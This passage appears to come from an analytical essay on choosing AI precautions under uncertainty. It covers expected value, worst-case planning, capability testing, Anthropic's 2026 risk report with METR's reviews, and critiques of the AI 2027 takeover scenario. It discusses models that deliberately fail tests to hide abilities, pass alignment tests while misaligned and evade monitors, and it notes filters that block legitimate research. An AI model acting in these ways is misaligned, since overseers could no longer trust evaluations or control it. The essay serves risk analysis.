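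Yudkowsky replies with the example of proteins. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how a protein folds without an enormous computer. Then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of most proteins very accurately, and he says the objection is now less common. AlphaFold 2 shows that computation can replace many experiments, but its developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No such archive exists for machines that place carbon atoms on diamond, and even simulations of a single tool for doing so gave conflicting results. A far better physicist than any human might resolve the conflict by calculation alone, or might need the experiment as much as we do. Nobody has shown which is true, and in the model with rounds of testing, the answer makes the difference between one year and four.

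Even a proven ability wouldn't show that an AI would use it against people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the book's conclusion as unsettled, and Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but doubts that it would certainly decide to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as thezvi summarises in his *Book Review*, that training tends to produce systems that pursue their goals tenaciously, because developers train AI to succeed at tasks and tenacious systems succeed more often. They also argue that these goals will only roughly match what the developers intended, much as evolution selected people for having children and left them with a taste for ice cream. This is a serious argument, but it is a forecast about the results of training. Drexler, who thinks unlimited goals are a design choice, makes the opposite forecast. Calculating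 what a superintelligence could build doesn't help to decide between them.

The AI would also need an opportunity, which depends partly on how capable everyone else is. Dismantling Mercury has a fixed difficulty, so a stronger mind can do at least as much of it as a weaker one. But a conflict gets harder to win as the other side improves. By the time an AI exists that could easily overpower the world of 2026, people might already be using thousands of nearly as capable systems to guard their computers and laboratories. The size of its lead would depend on the speed of takeoff.

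## When should decisions rest on what is possible and when on what is likely?

Companies and governments have to choose precautions against AI risks before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be or what a superintelligence would want. Some arguments show what an AI could do, and others estimate how likely an outcome is. Which kind they need depends on the rule they use to decide.

### Pricing a 2 percent chance

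Expected-value reasoning weights each outcome by its probability. If a harm has probability p and would cost H, and a precaution removes a share r of the risk, the precaution is worth buying if it costs less than

p × r × H

Suppose a company sees a 2 percent chance of an accident next year that would do $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million. Monitoring that would prevent half of such accidents is worth up to $100 million, so it is well worth buying for $20 million. Closing the laboratory for the year would certainly prevent the accident, but it would cost $1 billion, five times the expected loss. The company couldn't choose between monitoring and closing if it knew only that an accident was possible. Closing would be worth the cost only if the chance of an accident were at least 10 percent.

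The rule treats a 2 percent chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. That is reasonable for an organisation that faces many such risks and can survive any of them. But if the accident would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to pay more than $200 million to avoid the risk, just as people pay more for home insurance than they expect to lose. A society facing irreversible harm also has good reason to pay more than the expected loss.

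### Planning for the worst an adversary could do

Safety engineers often set probabilities aside once they have decided what to guard against. They list the conditions that a system must survive, such as an extreme flood for a dam or the loss of any one pump for a reactor, and reject designs that fail under any of them. They use probabilities to draw up the list, leaving out events as unlikely as an asteroid hitting the dam.

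In security, an adversary chooses where to attack. If a building has 100 doors and one is unlocked, a visitor who tries a single door at random has a 1 percent chance of getting in, while a burglar who tries them all is certain to get in. An AI system that keeps looking for ways around a restriction is more like the burglar, even if it means no harm.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a policy of this kind in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic wants its filters to let through almost no help with biological weapons, so they also block a lot of legitimate work. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. If one request in a million is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one that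 arrives. Amodei thinks the protection is worth the lost work, but to defend that view he needs some idea of how likely an attack is and how many people it could kill.

Planning for the worst case also means planning for safeguards to fail. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filtering for known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

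### What a capability test can rule out

An evaluator who wants to warn about a model needs a lower bound on what it can do, and a successful test provides one. In its June 2026 progress report, METR describes MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with Epoch AI. Agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Unless an agent has memorised the answer, one success shows that it can do the task. Even a low success rate can matter. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of working on each independent attempt, someone who tries 500 times has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

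An evaluator who wants to reassure people needs an upper bound on a model's ability. A failed test is weak evidence for one, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or the wrong tools. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the supporting software. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation".

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi discusses a test of whether that model could time occasional harmful actions to have the most effect. Anthropic had little confidence in the result because it had elicited the ability poorly. He would assume that future models have this ability, and he distrusts failures on such a test because a model with something to hide has an incentive to fail.

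A model's failure on a test should reassure an evaluator more when the test was more likely to reveal the ability. In the table, the evaluator starts with an estimate of 30 percent that the model has the ability.

| If the model has the ability, chance that the test reveals it | Chance that it has the ability, after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 0%, because the model would hide it | 30% |

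Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low in August, but the commentary notes that it did so with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Near-perfect scores still give a valid lower bound on what the models can do, but they can't show how far the models remain from a dangerous level.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

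Misalignment is the pursuit by an AI system of aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from it was low. The argument combines several kinds of reasoning:

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | An upper bound on ability, held with some probability |
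| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | A probability, based on earlier models, training methods and tests |
| The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Expected value |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment | Safety engineering, with a probability that it works |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | A universal claim that the analysis omits no important route to harm |

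The claim about threat modelling is hard to support because a single overlooked route would refute it. The probabilities also depend on one another. In an invented example, a 10 percent chance of strong covert capabilities, a 2 percent chance of hidden misalignment and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards fail would give a 0.08 percent chance of catastrophe if they were independent. But a model that is good at acting covertly would also be better at passing alignment tests and avoiding monitors. If such a model has a 10 percent chance of hidden misalignment and an 80 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.8 percent, ten times as high. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

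METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

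METR's conclusion therefore depends mostly on what the models could not yet do. This has an advantage over forecasting their behaviour, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals. But the conclusion applies only to the models METR considered, so each new model needs a new assessment. METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. If those models were a year short of a dangerous level at the old pace, reaching that level would take six months at the new one.

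In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even for the next few months. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests they report. She wants companies to make the evidence public, because people can't develop safety standards from private judgements they can't check.

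### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet through either a speed-up it has measured or one it forecasts. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an updated filing for its planned share sale that it might soon reach the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. This assessment was about future models, and the company had not identified any current model as past the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data.

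Others thought the observations might already have been enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading METR's evidence and Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

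A good reason to let a forecast trigger precautions is that measurement and preparation both take time. If a speed-up takes three months to show in the data and new safeguards take another six to build, a company that waits for the data will finish its safeguards nine months after the speed-up began. If the pace has doubled, those nine months will bring as much progress as 18 months did before. According to UA.News, Anthropic admits that it has not always recognised faster progress promptly.

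The drawback is that people can disagree about what "expected" means. One reader may take it to mean more likely than not, and another a one in five chance. Under the expected-value rule, a single threshold also seems too crude. A company should take cheap measures, such as extra monitoring, when the probability is still low, and costly ones only when it is higher. If one threshold triggers both, the cheap measures will tend to come too late or the costly ones too early.

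### Choosing without agreed probabilities

When people can't agree on the probabilities, they can look for an option that does tolerably well whoever is right. In 1993 Steven Bankes, a researcher at RAND, described a way to do this called "exploratory modelling". Analysts usually use what they know to build one model that predicts what will happen. Bankes argued that when they know too little for that, they should run many versions of a model with different assumptions and see which conclusions hold across them.

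Bankes and his RAND colleagues Robert Lempert and Steven Popper later developed the idea into a way of making decisions under deep uncertainty, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how much each outcome matters. The analysis goes in a loop:

1. List the options.
2. Run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
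3. Find the combinations in which the most promising option does badly.
4. Change the option to cope with them, and run it again.

RAND analysts have used exploratory modelling to test a southern Californian water agency's plans against a range of future climates. Exploratory modellers want an option that seldom fails, unlike exploratory engineers, who need one design that works.

People often compare options by regret, which is how much more an option costs in a given case than the best option for that case. The table gives invented costs, in billions of dollars, for three AI policies in three cases.

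| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, no danger | Fast progress, dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Monitoring, with a plan to pause | 2 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| A long pause now | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

Monitoring never costs more than $10 billion above the best choice, so it has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost for any probability of danger from about 4 to 73 percent. Two people who put the danger at 5 percent and 60 percent can therefore both choose monitoring without settling their disagreement.

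The approach relies less on probabilities but still depends on them. An analyst could add a case in which monitoring somehow causes a $1 trillion disaster, which would make monitoring look like the worst policy. To leave that case out, the analyst has to judge it too unlikely to matter.

### AI 2027 as a scenario

A scenario need not include any probabilities. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and its increasingly capable AI systems. By late 2025, OpenBrain has finished Agent-1, which is great at helping with AI research. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times human thinking speed. In 2028, Agent-5 is far beyond any human genius. In the darker of two endings, the AI has replaced humanity by 2035 with engineered creatures that approve of everything it does.

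*AI 2027* offers a best guess at what such a future might look like, with many predictions that people could check. Scott Alexander, a co-author, supported it in *Introducing AI 2027* by pointing to a scenario that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written in 2021. Alexander thought that four years later the earlier scenario read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the period.

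The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called the scenario a work of fiction. He complained that it presented one story without estimating its likelihood or seriously analysing alternatives, so readers would be persuaded by vivid writing rather than forecasting. He considered the scenario's opening claim, that superhuman AI would have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution, "pure speculation".

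Marcus illustrated the problem with eight conditions that the story needs. He assumed that they were independent and that each had a 5 percent chance, which gives a combined chance of about 4 in 100 billion. The calculation illustrates his point about long stories but is a poor estimate of this one, because an AI that is excellent at research would make most of the later steps more likely. If each step had a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 0.4 percent chance. Marcus also says that a late step delays the timeline. Multiplying the chances that each step arrives on time gives the probability that the story keeps to its schedule, which is much lower than the probability that something similar happens a few years later.

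His point about the scenario's technical appendix is better supported. The appendix gives forecasts from three sources for when AI would become superhuman at coding, and only one of them puts the chance of this by 2027 as high as 50 percent. The story's dates were therefore earlier than most of the forecasts published with it, and someone who read only the story would not have known this.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's account of why they wrote the scenario partly answers Marcus, though they do not mention him when they grade the scenario. They use a story with no probabilities to help produce a forecast. They write down a detailed path, compare it with events, and then adjust the rest to run faster or slower. The scenario has AI fully automating coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. They estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate,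 full automation would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. They moved the date to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

The adjustment assumes that events will follow the same path at a different speed. But AI 2027 had the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later put the lead among the top American companies at no more than two months. The size of the lead matters for decisions, because a company nine months ahead could pause for half a year and still be ahead.

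The estimate of the pace also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to keep these from dominating, and got 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent.

Marcus doubted that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. He was largely right, since Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that AI was then helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of the work. But he was wrong to expect such agents to remain in a demonstration phase for years. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to that by October.

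### Imaginable harms and unprecedented ones

If a harm deserved a response just for being possible, the list of harms to address would be endless and there would be no way to rank them. Nordmann made this complaint about nanotechnology, and the problem is worse when the stakes are very high. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people means eight expected deaths, while a one in a trillion chance means less than a hundredth of one. Nobody can tell those probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so anyone who can imagine a terrible enough outcome can use expected value to justify almost any expense.

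*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is about people who state a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It recommends examining the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind figures that look precise. This is good advice, and it applies to less exotic dangers too, since, as the article notes, software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage. The article also says that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. That is itself a forecast from past cases, and it is least reliable for a technology with no close precedent.

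Relying on forecasts alone is also a problem, because forecasts can be wrong and forecasts of catastrophes are hard to correct. The AI Futures Project's model had assigned a very low probability to the speed-up that METR later reported. Forecasters can learn from a mistake like that, but they can't learn much about a catastrophe that has not happened. Ten years without an accident are 82 percent likely if the yearly risk is 2 percent and 95 percent likely if it is half a percent, so a decade without one does little to show which figure is right. Yet for a $10 billion accident, a precaution that costs $100 million a year and is certain to work is worth buying at 2 percent but not at half a percent. The $20 million monitoring, which prevents half of such accidents, is worth buying at either figure.
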